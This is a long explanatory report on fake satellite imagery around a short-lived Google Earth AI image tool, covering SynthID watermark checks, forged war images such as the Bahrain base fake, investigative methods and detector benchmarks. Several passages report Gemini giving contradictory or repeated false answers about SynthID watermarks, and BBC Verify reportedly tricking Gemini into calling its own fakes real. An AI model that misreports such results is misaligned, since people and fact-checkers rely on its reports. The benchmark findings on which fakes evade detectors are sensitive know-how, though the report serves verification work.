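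The best-known result came from Hive, a company that sells software for detecting AI images without a watermark. Three publications described it differently:

- PC Gamer wrote that Van Ess had given Hive a clip of himself creating the picture of refugees at the Mexican border, and that Hive was 99.2% certain it was real.
- Tech Brew wrote that a popular detector gave a screen recording of his fake imagery a 0.8% likelihood of being AI.
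- BOOM wrote that Hive had scanned "one such visual" and returned 1% for "AI Generated Video" and 0% for "Deepfake".

These are almost certainly the same test, since 99.2% real means 0.8% AI, which rounds to 1%. BOOM calls the file a "video", which confirms that it was a recording and not a still image.

Hive was arguably right, since the file was a genuine recording of a computer screen, as PC Gamer pointed out, and the screen showed a fake. We can't tell from this result whether Hive would have recognised the fake if it had been given the picture alone. The result is still a practical problem because people often share screen recordings on social media, and a viewer who saw "1% AI" might easily conclude that the refugees were real.

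Van Ess's other test is more worrying for Google. BOOM reports that he ran his images through a Google tool called VerifyAI, which found no SynthID. BOOM doesn't describe the files he used. If they were the original pictures or tightly cropped screenshots, either the mark was missing or the tool failed to find it. Google advises users to crop screenshots tightly and not to upload collages, so a file that also showed the toolbar and some of the real map would have been harder to check. A screen recording would have been harder still if the fake appeared in only part of the frame.

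BOOM also reports that BBC Verify "managed to trick Gemini into calling its own fakes real". The word "trick" suggests that the journalists did more than upload a picture and ask. They may have altered the file or worded the question in a particular way, and without knowing which, an outsider can't tell whether the watermark, the detector or the chatbot failed. That makes at least two reported failures of Google's own checks, but there isn't enough detail to say how often an ordinary user would have met one.

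### When Gemini gives the wrong answer

Most people check for a SynthID watermark by uploading a picture to Gemini and asking about it, rather than using the decoder directly. Gemini has to call the decoder, get the result for the right file and report it correctly. It can go wrong at any of these steps, so the accuracy figures from the SynthID paper don't apply to Gemini's answers.

The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes a case from January. The White House had posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had earlier posted a version in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The Intercept uploaded to Gemini the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. Gemini's response was that SynthID indicated the use of Google AI in both copies of the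 White House picture, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on these results.

Google could not reproduce the result and asked the reporters to try again. This time Gemini called the crying picture "an authentic photograph" and didn't mention SynthID. It also described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, although the picture showed her in tears. Less than an hour later, Gemini answered that SynthID had found the picture was not made with Google AI.

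The picture was doctored. Levy Armstrong's lawyer said she had not cried, and the White House did not dispute that it had altered the image. It is unclear whether anyone used Google's AI to do it. Gemini gave opposite answers to that question and attributed both to SynthID, so at least one was wrong. Outsiders could not tell which, because they had no easy way to run the SynthID detector without Gemini.

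In July, Schenk found a more regular fault, which he described in *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. He tested Gemini with an AI-generated picture, a real photograph and a short video of each kind. In four separate chats, he uploaded one real and one AI-generated file in turn and asked about SynthID each time. Gemini always repeated its first answer for the second file, so it missed the mark in AI-generated files that followed real ones and reported a mark in real files that followed AI-generated ones.

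Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files. Schenk suspected that it came from putting the detector inside a chatbot, and recommended starting a new chat for every check. OpenAI now also marks its pictures with SynthID and has a separate website for checking them.

Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem everywhere, and Schenk's tests appeared to confirm this. The Google Earth tool launched two weeks later, so this fault probably doesn't explain what Van Ess and BBC Verify found. It doesn't explain The Intercept's results very well either, since Gemini had distinguished between the files in the first test and then changed its answer about the same picture.

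Google's detector also seems to have produced false alarms after the episode. In October, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

"Made or edited" includes minor changes. In principle, a photographer could use a Google AI tool to remove a litter bin from an otherwise genuine picture, and the SynthID result would be accurate but most people would misread it. A mark on a satellite image of a bombed hospital would therefore be a good reason to look for the original, but it would not prove that somebody had invented the damage.

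### Why "no watermark found" proves little

Finding no mark in an image is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose, for illustration, that a newsroom receives 1,000 suspect images, half of them fake, and its software can read a mark in 40% of the fakes. Suppose also, for now, that the software never raises a false alarm.

The software finds marks in 200 of the 500 fakes. It finds none in the other 300 fakes or in the 500 real images. Of those 800 unmarked images, 300 (37.5%) are fake. Before the check, any given image had a 50% chance of being fake, so finding no mark lowers that chance by only 12.5 percentage points.

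A positive result is far more informative. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the software would wrongly flag an average of only 0.5 of the 500 real images, so more than 99% of the flagged images would be fake.

The value of a clean result depends mainly on how many fakes carry a readable mark. If 95% of them did, only 25 fakes would come back clean alongside the 500 real images, and the chance that a clean image is fake would fall to just under 5%. If none did, that chance would stay at 50%.

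The real share is unknown, but it is probably well below 100%. Many image models don't add SynthID, and a forger who knows about it can choose one of them. Editing a picture by hand doesn't add it either. Gemini recognises only the marks of Google's own tools, so it would miss one that OpenAI had added.

Google's help page is therefore misleading when it says that if Gemini finds no watermark, the picture "wasn't created or edited by Google AI". Further down, the same page says that the mark may become undetectable after many alterations. It is safer to conclude only that Gemini found no mark. The picture may still have come from Google, another company's AI or someone with ordinary editing software.

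Gowal and colleagues discuss a way to catch some of the pictures that a watermark check misses. A company can store a fingerprint, a compact numerical description, of every picture its AI makes, and later search for close matches to a suspicious picture. This could work even if the watermark is gone. But storage is expensive, and the chance of a false match grows with the number of stored fingerprints, so the company would have to delete old ones after a while. Google doesn't mention fingerprints in its instructions for the Google Earth tool.

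### Do labels change what people believe?

An invisible watermark doesn't help people who never check for it. The Federation of American Scientists argued that a casual observer who sees a dubious satellite image won't check it, and that Google was leaving its own work to users. Google also makes regular checking harder by requiring users to sign in to Gemini and upload one file at a time, and by limiting them to about ten images in 24 hours.

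This objection is strong, though not every viewer has to check. One fact-checker who gets a positive result can warn thousands of people, as happened with the McConnell hoax. But the warning comes after a delay, and PC Gamer's writer expected people to react to a fake and share it at once, and doubted that those who had believed it would come back for the correction.

A visible label reaches viewers before they react, but it may not change their minds. The evidence on this in the Google Earth coverage concerns text. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong about her group's unfinished research on AI chatbots that give false information. Even when the chatbot came with a warning such as "AI chatbots can make mistakes", incorrect advice made users significantly more likely to say they would do something harmful. Black concluded that ordinary disclosures often fail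 to put people off bad advice.

This is a reason to doubt that a small Gemini mark would have been enough, but the two kinds of label are quite different. A chatbot's warning appears next to good and bad answers alike, so it doesn't help the user tell them apart. A mark on a Google Earth picture would have identified that particular scene as AI-made. Such a specific label probably works better, but Black's research didn't test that.

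A proper experiment would show people the same fake crater with no label, with a small mark in the corner, and with a plain sentence such as "AI-generated: this crater does not exist", then ask them whether the bombing happened. It should also include genuine images with no label, because people who get used to seeing labels on fakes may become too trusting of unlabeled images. That would be a serious side effect because anyone can crop the label off a fake.

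### What European law requires

Hong presented SynthID as Google's way of complying with the European Union's AI Act. Article 50 of the Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for companies that provide AI systems and for those who use them.

The Act requires providers to mark images that AI made or altered in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect them. The marking must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. The Act exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the input. Adding a nuclear plant to a valley would hardly qualify. An invisible mark can meet this duty, so the Act doesn't require Google to put a visible one on every picture.

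Users must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act's definition covers AI images that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic AI image of a crater beside a real hospital in Gaza would qualify. Evidently artistic or satirical works need only lighter disclosure.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both duties were to start on 2 August 2026, two days after Google withdrew the tool. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to meet the marking duty, so the deadline for a model such as Nano Banana 2 may be later than the one in the original text. On either timetable, Article 50 did not yet require Google to mark its pictures on 30 and 31 July.

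The disclosure duty also has a large gap for cases like this one. It applies to companies, public bodies and people acting professionally, but the Act's definition of a user excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A news site that published a fake crater would have to disclose that AI had made it, but someone who posted the same picture as a private prank would not.

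## Faked satellite images before the Google Earth tool

The Russian satellite images of the MH17 crash, which Bellingcat checked against Google Earth, show that a government can mislead people with a largely genuine picture. The crash killed all 298 people on board on 17 July 2014, and Russia's defence ministry said the images dated from that day. The ministry's Picture 4 showed a Ukrainian anti-aircraft missile battalion at Avdiivka, north of Donetsk. Picture 5 showed two Buk missile launchers near the village of Zaroshchenske. Together they suggested that Ukraine had weapons in place to shoot the plane down.

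DW's *Fake MH17 satellite pics* (2015) explains that Bellingcat used a farmer's field to date Picture 4. In Google Earth's archive, the field had no rows in May but had them on 2 July and 21 July. The field had no rows in the ministry's Picture 4. If that picture was taken on 17 July, the rows must have vanished after 2 July and come back by 21 July. Bellingcat concluded that the picture was taken between 1 and 18 June, about a month before the crash. It also concluded from the soil and vegetation in Picture 5 that this picture was taken before 15 July.

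The missile battalion was probably real and had been where the ministry said it was, but a month earlier than the ministry claimed. This kind of deception requires no image software, because a false date is enough.

Bellingcat also argued that somebody had edited both pictures. It measured how strongly each area reacted to compression, because a pasted area can react differently from its surroundings. It concluded that somebody had very probably added clouds to Picture 4, hiding ground that investigators could have compared with the archive, and it found signs of editing around some vehicles in Picture 5. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about the field, which anyone with Google Earth could check. Smooth and detailed areas react differently even in an untouched picture, and readers had to trust Bellingcat's judgement that the clouds alone couldn't explain the difference.

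In November 2014, Russian state television broadcast a picture of a fighter jet firing at the airliner. Analysts quickly identified the picture as fake, according to *OSINT Field Notes #13*, an issue of Strick's newsletter on open-source investigation (Strick, 2026).

### Map services that hide military sites

Map services also alter satellite images, usually to hide something. In 2018, the Federation of American Scientists reported that the Russian service Yandex had blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey. The blurs instead revealed the sites' exact locations to anyone who scrolled across the map. In 2026, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that Yandex had started blurring sites in Russia too. Google has blurred military sites and prisons in France and Belgium, so its own maps already included altered images before July.

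Painting over a site is more deceptive than blurring it, because viewers may not notice that anything is missing. In 2013, Hans Kristensen of the Federation reported that he had bought an aerial picture of Volkel, a Dutch air base, in which trees, fields and invented roads covered a weapons storage area. Israel's official map shows fake farms and deserts in place of several military facilities. In 2022, Strick shared a view of Seoul from the South Korean service Naver Maps in which copied forest covered a military area. Google Earth blurs the same area, while an archive run by the mapping company Esri shows the buildings and roads there.

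The Finnish broadcaster Yle reported a similar case on 17 August 2026, after Google had withdrawn its tool. On Yandex's map, squares of copied trees covered a Russian military facility near St Petersburg. Strick called the edit "a pretty poor effort" because the patches repeated so obviously. Other map services showed the facility.

The Federation worries that governments will get better at this. A state could ask a map company under its influence to edit a new missile silo to look like ordinary ground, with no blur or repeated trees to reveal the change. The Federation acknowledges that this wouldn't fool another country's military intelligence, but it could fool researchers who depend on public maps. A recent enough picture from another provider, if one existed, would still expose the edit. The Google Earth tool could not have hidden a silo like this because it didn't change the shared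 map.

### The Bahrain fake

In wartime, forgers add damage to satellite images more often than they hide buildings. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a doctored image circulated that supposedly showed damage from a Pakistani strike on India's Adampur air base. Damien Symon, who analyses satellite images, compared it with recent pictures and exposed it as fake in a post that had 770,000 views.

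A fake showing a US base in Bahrain the following year is better documented. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones and missiles struck the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Manama. BBC Verify confirmed several videos of the strikes. By that evening, a pair of overhead pictures of the base was on Facebook. The "before" picture showed intact buildings and a white dome, and the "after" picture showed the dome and other buildings badly damaged.

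The "before" picture was genuine. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) matched it to a Google Earth image dated 10 February 2025, including the positions of the vehicles. *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026), a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, traced the picture to Google Maps, which shares much of its imagery with Google Earth.

The "after" picture was an AI-altered copy of the "before" picture. Summers checked it with Google's detector, which found a SynthID watermark, indicating that Google AI had generated all or part of the image. BBC Verify also found the watermark. The forger had therefore combined a Google Earth view with a Google image model five months before Google offered both in one tool. The forger most likely uploaded the real view and asked the model to add bomb damage, but nobody has published the prompt or identified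 the forger.

In *Inconsistencies In Before/After Image Showing Damage To US Base In Bahrain*, Schenk (2026) overlaid the two images, aligning them by the buildings in the bottom left corner. The after image had two extra structures on a nearly flat roof, new solar panels, and buildings at the top that had changed shape. Explosions could not have added the structures. Builders could have added them if the images were taken months apart, but then the parked vehicles would have moved, and they were in exactly the same places. BBC Verify counted three vehicles that had supposedly not moved in a year.

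### Bahrain or Qatar, and how many views?

Reports differ on the location but are compatible, because some name the place in the picture and others the place in the caption. The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted the pair of images on X, describing it as showing an American radar in Qatar. The AFP report *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) therefore begins with a devastated base in Qatar and then explains that the picture showed Bahrain. BOOM also gives both places, while NPR mentions only Bahrain.

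The Qatar caption probably came from an Iranian military announcement. On 28 February, the Tehran Times relayed a statement by Iran's Revolutionary Guard that it had "completely destroyed" an American radar in Qatar with a range of 5,000 kilometres. Thompson (2026), in *Fake Image Of Destroyed Early Warning AN/FPS-132 Radar In Qatar*, notes that this post had no picture. An image of a wrecked white dome would have illustrated the claim.

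The newspaper may not have made the fake itself. Schenk took a screenshot of the pair, posted on Facebook without a description, at 21:49 UTC on 28 February. BBC Verify wrote that the picture shared by the Tehran Times began to spread the next day. The gap could be short, since it was past midnight in Bahrain when Schenk took his screenshot. But if the Facebook post came first, the newspaper could have put its own caption on somebody else's picture.

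Other posts gave the location as Al Udeid, the large American air base outside Doha, although Thompson's coordinates for the radar are about 65 kilometres north of the base. Thompson was checking a different fake, which an X account posted on 3 March to illustrate the same claim. It showed a radar with one octagonal antenna face, whereas the real one has three circular faces and is part of a much larger building.

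The view counts for the fake also measure different things, so all three could be right. DW gives more than 950,000 views for the Tehran Times post alone. AFP's "millions of views" covers the picture's spread across social media in several languages, without a breakdown. Tech Policy Press' *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen* counts hundreds of thousands of views before BBC Verify and others exposed the fake.

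BOOM's claim that the picture passed 950,000 views "before it got fact-checked" is more doubtful, because Schenk was already examining it on the first evening. By 3 March, Summers could cite checks by BBC Verify and the fact-checking site Misbar. DW published its figure on 29 March, so some of those views, perhaps many, came after the first corrections. A view is also counted whenever the post appears on a screen, possibly to someone who came to look at a famous fake, so the total doesn't show how many people were fooled.

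### What the genuine images showed

Iran really had damaged the base. A satellite image taken by the company Planet Labs on 1 March showed that a major building and two radomes, the domes that cover radar antennas, had been destroyed, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). A Planet image from 6 March showed damage to another building. The Maritime Executive's *Satellite Imaging Reveals Drone Strike Damage at US Navy Base in Bahrain* (2026) describes a New York Times analysis that also found two large domes destroyed, along with half of a warehouse complex.

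Summers adds that genuine images published by Reuters showed damage to the same white dome as in the fake, but the damage to the other buildings looked different. The forger may have guessed correctly or seen footage from the ground, since a picture on Bahraini social media showed an Iranian drone diving at a large dome on the base.

Part of the false caption turned out to be true. Satellite images from early March appeared to show damage to one face of the radar in Qatar, and photographs that Al Jazeera published in April showed burnt components and wiring. The Aviationist (2026) could not tell from them whether the radar still worked or how long repairs would take, so the Revolutionary Guard's claim of complete destruction remained unproven. Although the picture was fake, Iran had hit both targets.

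Iranian media also published many genuine satellite images. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026) carries a Washington Post investigation of 128 satellite images from Iranian state-affiliated outlets. The reporters confirmed 109 of them, or 85%, by comparing them with European and commercial images. They excluded the other 19 because the comparison was inconclusive, and they found no manipulation in any of the 128. The Tehran Times fake was apparently not in the set, so it was unusual among the images that Iranian outlets published.

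DW partly blames the spread of fakes on a shortage of real images, because the commercial satellite companies Planet and Vantor restricted their pictures of the region during the war at the American government's request. The shortage may help explain later fakes, but the Bahrain fake appeared on the first day of the war, before the restrictions began.

### Did the button make faking easier?

By July 2026, forgers could already fake satellite images without Google's tool. DW had written in March that AI tools made it "trivial" to take a real view from Google Earth or Bing Maps and add effects to it. An X user claimed that one such picture showed burning oil fields in Qatar, although Gemini's watermark was still visible in the corner. Islam, writing for the fact-checking site Dismislab, found that one post of the fake with the painted aircraft had more than 224,000 reactions and 12,000 shares.

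BOOM argues that the Bahrain fake took several manual steps, which Google then "collapsed" into one prompt, but this exaggerates the saving. Without Google's tool, a forger finds the place in Google Earth, takes a screenshot, uploads it to an image generator, types a prompt and downloads the result. The tool removed the upload, but the forger still had to open a project, find the place, click "Create image", type a prompt and take a screenshot of the result, because Google allowed no downloads. For somebody who knows both programs, the difference is perhaps a minute.

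The button didn't much reduce the skill needed to fake an image either, because image models had already reduced it. Whoever altered the picture of Volkel before 2013 had to make the invented roads and fields fit the real ones, while the Bahrain forger could leave that to the model. Someone who wanted a lot of fakes might even have preferred the Gemini app, since its free limit was apparently higher than the button's.

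An extra minute is more likely to deter a casual user than a propagandist. A bored student looking at his school in Google Earth, for example, might never think of opening an image generator unless he saw a button for it. Jake Godin's prediction that the tool would make fakes proliferate is most plausible for such users. Brady Africk, who analyses satellite images at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, likewise told AFP that the tool would have made convincing fakes easier to produce. Neither estimated how many more fakes there would be, and one day was too short to measure any increase.

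Faked satellite images used real coordinates before the tool existed. According to Malwarebytes, the tool's advantage is that it uses real satellite images, so the buildings and landscape in a fake are accurate. The Bahrain forger got the same advantage from a single captured view.

More importantly, the tool added Google's name. A user could make a screen recording that began with the real globe and ended with a fake nuclear plant, all inside Google Earth. A forger using a separate image generator could paste a fake into a picture of Google Earth's window, but would have needed more work to produce a convincing recording. If Van Ess was right that such fakes gain credibility from the map, that credibility was harder to get with the older method.

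### Did the tool's images deceive anyone?

Nobody has publicly identified an image from the tool that deceived many people during its day online. The images that became well known were demonstrations. NPR labeled its image of a flooded Capitol as AI-generated, and Van Ess's widely viewed post was a warning.

The false school labels and invented military positions that GeoConfirmed reported come closest to real misuse. But the post quoted in The Straits Times doesn't identify any image or account, or mention anyone who was fooled. It also describes people who "experiment with manipulating the information environment", some of whom may have been testers. Google's complaint about screenshots that appeared to break its rules is just as ambiguous, since those screenshots could have included the journalists' fakes.

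The one day the tool was available would have been long enough for a serious deception. In 2023, an AI image of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly unsettled the financial markets, according to The Straits Times. If an image from the Google Earth tool had had a similar effect, reporters already covering the tool would very likely have noticed.

Smaller deceptions and later ones are harder to rule out. Someone who took a screenshot on 30 July could post it during a war years from now.

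## How investigators and software detect a faked satellite image

A satellite image on social media usually comes with a claim that a place looked this way on a given day. An investigator can test that claim without knowing whether AI made the picture. Strick recommends starting with the claim, and treats close inspection of the pixels as one of several checks, alongside the source, place and date. He adds that an AI edit less repetitive than the copied trees near St Petersburg could have been harder to identify from the image alone.

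### Checking a crater beside a hospital

Suppose an account on X posts an overhead picture of a large crater in a hospital car park. The caption names the town and says a missile struck on 10 January.

An investigator first searches for earlier copies, because whoever reposted the picture may have written a new caption or cropped out a credit. She then looks for the supplier. Few organisations operate satellites that can take such a picture, and companies such as Planet keep catalogues of what their satellites photographed and when. If the post names a company, she can check its catalogue for the place and date and ask the company whether the picture is genuine. This post doesn't name one, which is a little suspicious, but people often drop the credits from real images too.

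Next she finds the hospital in Google Earth. The L-shaped roof and the roundabout outside both match, so the picture shows the right place. Then she goes back through the dated views. The one from 28 March of the previous year has the same 14 cars in the same parking spaces and a lorry at the same point halfway around the roundabout. So somebody has probably added a crater to the March view, just as the Bahrain forger added damage to an old view of the naval base.

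The shadows provide another test of the date, which would work even if she had never found the March view. On flat ground,

tan(height of the sun in degrees) = height of the building ÷ length of its shadow.

The hospital has four storeys, so it is about 12 metres tall, and its shadow is 9 metres long. That puts the sun 53 degrees above the horizon. But the town is at 33 degrees north, where the sun gets no higher than about 35 degrees on 10 January, so the shadow should be at least 17 metres long. Her estimate of the building's height could be wrong, but even a 9-metre building would put the sun at 45 degrees, which is still too high for January. The sun would be at 53 degrees on a morning in late March.

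The crater is 40 metres across, measured against the parking spaces, yet the cars next to it are clean and perfectly parked. The wall farthest from the sun is dark, as it would be on a mound, whereas in a real hole the wall nearest the sun is in shadow. Small stones are visible on the rim, although the painted lines between the cars are blurred. The best commercial satellites take pictures with pixels about 30 centimetres wide, too coarse to show a small stone.

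Errors in details such as light and scale are strong evidence that a satellite image is fake, but the absence of errors is only weak evidence that it is real, because image models often get these details right.

Finally, she looks for an independent picture. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and anyone can download the images for free. Each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres, so a crater 40 metres across would fill about a dozen of them. She compares the images from 8 and 13 January and sees no change in the car park.

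She can now report that the picture is false, but not that nothing hit the hospital, because a smaller weapon could have done damage that Sentinel-2 doesn't show.

### When other pictures don't settle it

If the claimed crater were 6 metres across, it would cover less than a third of one Sentinel-2 pixel. The pixel might change colour slightly, but a parked lorry or a wet patch could do the same. Tanks and cars are also too small to identify. The investigator would need a commercial image, in which the same crater could be 20 pixels wide.

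Coarse satellite images can help confirm that the damage shown in a more detailed picture is real. The Washington Post used European images from Sentinel-2 to check Iranian pictures, as Kelevitch explains in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (2026). With the help of the Sentinel-2 images, the newspaper documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. This method works well for something as large as a burnt-out warehouse, but badly for a single damaged vehicle.

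Sentinel-2 also can't photograph the ground through cloud. Two cloudy passes in a row could leave an investigator without a usable picture for two weeks, by which time somebody may have filled in the crater. The EU's Sentinel-1 satellites use radar, which works through cloud and at night, but their images are also coarse and take more training to read.

Sometimes two providers' images differ because one provider has hidden something. The Federation of American Scientists points out that an uncensored view is often easy to find on another platform, especially one based in a country with different laws. Purchased images can also be altered, as the picture of Volkel was.

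### Suppliers that withhold images

During the war with Iran, Planet and other American companies restricted their Middle East images, probably in stages. DW reported restrictions in March, while Kelevitch writes that the companies had withheld their images since April. In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored its Middle East images.

That same month, on 13 July, EU foreign ministers agreed to hold back free European Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of parts of the Middle East for 24 hours, according to InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026). The images normally appear within a few hours. The United States had asked in May for the delay. Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026) gives the affected area as the Gulf. In November, Libnanews' *Images satellites : l’UE confirme des restrictions* (2026)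 reported that an investigation had also documented a 24-hour lag for Gaza and the West Bank.

The EU had therefore already agreed to the delay when Google launched its image tool. An extra day is an inconvenience for an investigator who may have to wait five days for the satellite anyway. Losing the detailed commercial images is much worse, because a 6-metre crater is too small to see in Sentinel-2 images.

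The American restrictions returned in the autumn. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) describes a New York Times report on new pressure to withhold detailed images of conflict zones. The article is illustrated with a Planet image of a Saudi airport from 18 September, so the company was releasing at least some pictures of the region by then. On 2 December, *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026), also citing the New York Times, reported that satellite companies were limiting access at the request of the American government, their main customer. The House Intelligence Committee had asked for a plan to regulate the whole industry.

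Officials say they fear that Iran will use the images to target American forces. According to the headline of Abdel-Ghani's article, Washington wants to hide the effects of its own strikes. A restriction covering the whole region would serve both purposes.

It may not work for long. Kevin O'Connell, whom NEWSru.co.il describes as head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily supply pictures of the same places. A Chinese image would give investigators a useful second source, though a Chinese company may want to please its own government.

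### How a detector learns

An automatic detector needs only the suspicious picture, so investigators can use it even when they have no other image of the place for comparison. Developers train a neural network on many satellite images labeled as real or generated until it gives high scores to the fakes and low scores to the real images.

Nobody tells the network which differences between real and fake images matter. It may learn to recognise traces of the image generator, but if all the real images in the collection came from one satellite, it may learn to recognise that satellite instead. Such a detector would score well in its developers' tests but label real images from other satellites as fake.

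*SFNet* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of trace in faked images. Spatial traces, such as bent roads, blurred edges and odd textures, are in the visible scene. Frequency traces show up when software separates a picture into patterns of light and dark, from gradual changes across a field to the fine grain of a roof. GANs, an older type of image generator, typically make a small picture and enlarge it in steps. Each enlargement fills in new pixels between the old ones, which can leave a faint, regular pattern in the fine grain.

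Genuine satellite images can have similar flaws. Haze and distance blur them, and the processing that fits a picture to a map can distort buildings. Qi and colleagues warn that a detector may mistake these effects for forgery. *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) compared two detectors, which were right 87% and 95% of the time. The weaker one sometimes flagged real deserts and cloudy stretches of ocean as fake. But the training and test fakes came from the same collections of GAN images, so these scores don't show how well either detector would handle images from a newer generator.

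Detectors can also go out of date. Geo-DefakeHop, which looks for traces of GANs in fine detail, got every picture right when Qi and colleagues trained it on real and GAN-made images of Beijing and tested it on Seattle. When they then tried it on fakes from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture, its accuracy was 70%. The pictures in that test were also infrared rather than ordinary colour, so the new generator may not explain the whole difference.

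Their own detector, SFNet, uses both kinds of trace and scored 94% and 82% on the two tests. It also scored 82% on a third collection that mixed several forgery methods. This last score is less impressive than it sounds, because another detector scored 72% on the same collection while apparently doing little more than giving the more common answer.

### Unfamiliar generators

Training a detector on more fakes improves its accuracy, but only on fakes of the same kind. *RSFAKE-1M* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 500,000 real satellite images and 500,000 fakes from ten diffusion models. Existing detectors classified only 50% to 61% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A standard network trained on the collection reached 99.9%.

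The researchers then trained the network on fakes from one model at a time. After training on fakes from one text-based generator, it detected almost every fake from a sister model but scored between 50% and 54% on the other eight, close to guessing. The best training material was fakes from RSPaint, which repaints part of a real overhead picture. A network trained on them averaged 91% across all ten models, but scored only 57% on one.

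The newest and most demanding test is in *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. The paper presents a collection of 18,410 images, with real pictures from six sources and generated ones from eight models. The researchers trained five detectors on three of the real sources and five of the generators, then tested them in three ways. The first test used new pictures from the same sources and generators. The second used fakes from the other three generators. The third kept those fakes but took its real pictures from the three remaining sources.

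| Detector | Familiar sources and generators | New generators | New generators and new real sources | Real images wrongly flagged in the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 18% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 7% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 86% | 69% | 46% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 21% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 32% |

The first four detectors' results were excellent in the first test but mediocre in the last. Co-SPY wrongly flagged nearly half of the real images, so a newsroom using it on unfamiliar pictures would often mistake genuine ones for fakes.

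The second and third tests used the same 1,000 fakes, so any change in results between them comes from the real images. The worst source was OrbitalNet, a collection of building images. Co-SPY flagged 272 of its 333 pictures as fake. OrbitalNet's pictures came from the same satellites as two of the training collections, so different processing or scenery, not an unfamiliar camera, must have confused the detector. Many of the hardest pictures had clouds, low contrast or empty landscapes. Increasing the contrast reduced AIDE's false alarms on OrbitalNet from 100 to 81 but raised DINOv3-sup's from 40 to 44.

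The results for individual generators are the most relevant to the Google Earth tool. The detectors missed at most 10% of the fakes from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which made its pictures from text alone, but 42% to 70% of those from RSPaint. DINOv3-sup, the most accurate detector overall in the last test, did worst on RSPaint's fakes.

Of the three unfamiliar generators, RSPaint is the closest to the Google tool because it also changes part of a real overhead picture. A model that starts with real roads and roofs has fewer chances to make a mistake. Among the familiar generators, the hardest fakes to catch came mostly from NeDS, which adds disaster damage to real scenes.

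A newsroom that downloaded a general AI-image detector would probably do worse still. Arndt and colleagues tried three ready-made versions of AIDE that had not been trained on satellite images. In the last test they scored 64% to 73%, and one flagged 58% of the real pictures as fake.

### Finding the altered part

These detectors give one result for the whole picture, which is of limited use if the hospital is real and only the crater is fake. Localization software marks the pixels that have probably been altered, so an investigator can see which part to check.

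Researchers often grade this software with an F1 score, which combines the share of marked pixels that were altered with the share of altered pixels that the software marked. A perfect score is 1. If a forger altered 1,000 pixels and the software marked 1,000, 750 of them correctly, both shares would be 75% and the F1 score would be 0.75.

Arndt and colleagues tested a program named TruFor on several kinds of edit. As downloaded, it averaged 0.62. After training on their images it averaged 0.80, but the type of edit still mattered:

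| Type of edit | TruFor as downloaded | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Random square pasted from another image | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| AI-made patch pasted into the original | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Object copied within the same image | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Whole image redrawn by AI to change one part | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The last row is closest to the Google Earth tool, which returned a whole new picture even for a small change. When a forger pastes an AI-made patch into an original, the pixels around it are still real, and the software can look for the difference. If AI has redrawn everything, the hospital and the crater may carry the same traces. The size of the change also mattered most for this type of edit, and TruFor as downloaded found large changes more easily than small ones. For the other types, size was a poor predictor of the score.

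Training on the wrong examples can make the software worse. A version of TruFor trained on an older collection of satellite images scored 0.95 on that collection but 0.27 on the new one, where the downloaded version had scored more than twice as high.

In August 2026 the same laboratory released a much smaller test set, described in *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026). It contains 30 altered images and 30 untouched ones. The smallest altered patches are 16 pixels wide, or about 5 to 16 metres on the ground. The researchers chose plausible places for the inserted objects by hand and matched the AI-made ones to their real size, so none are oversized like PC Gamer's building-sized tanks.

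They gave no detector scores, so the set doesn't yet show how well software finds such small edits. It will also allow only rough comparisons of whole-image detectors, since one missed fake out of 30 changes the detection rate by more than three percentage points.

### Compressed files and Nano Banana

Suspicious pictures often reach a newsroom as screenshots or as copies that several websites have compressed. JPEG compression discards some fine detail, where many frequency traces are. Developers can prepare a detector for this by compressing and blurring some of the training images. Arndt and colleagues did so for AIDE, but neither they nor the August paper reported how accuracy changed on compressed copies or screenshots.

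*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tests detectors for AI images in general on pictures that people have sent online or re-digitized, for instance by photographing a screen. Overhead views would need their own test, because real ones are already blurred and heavily processed. Until someone runs that test, there is no good figure for how much accuracy a satellite-image detector loses on a compressed file.

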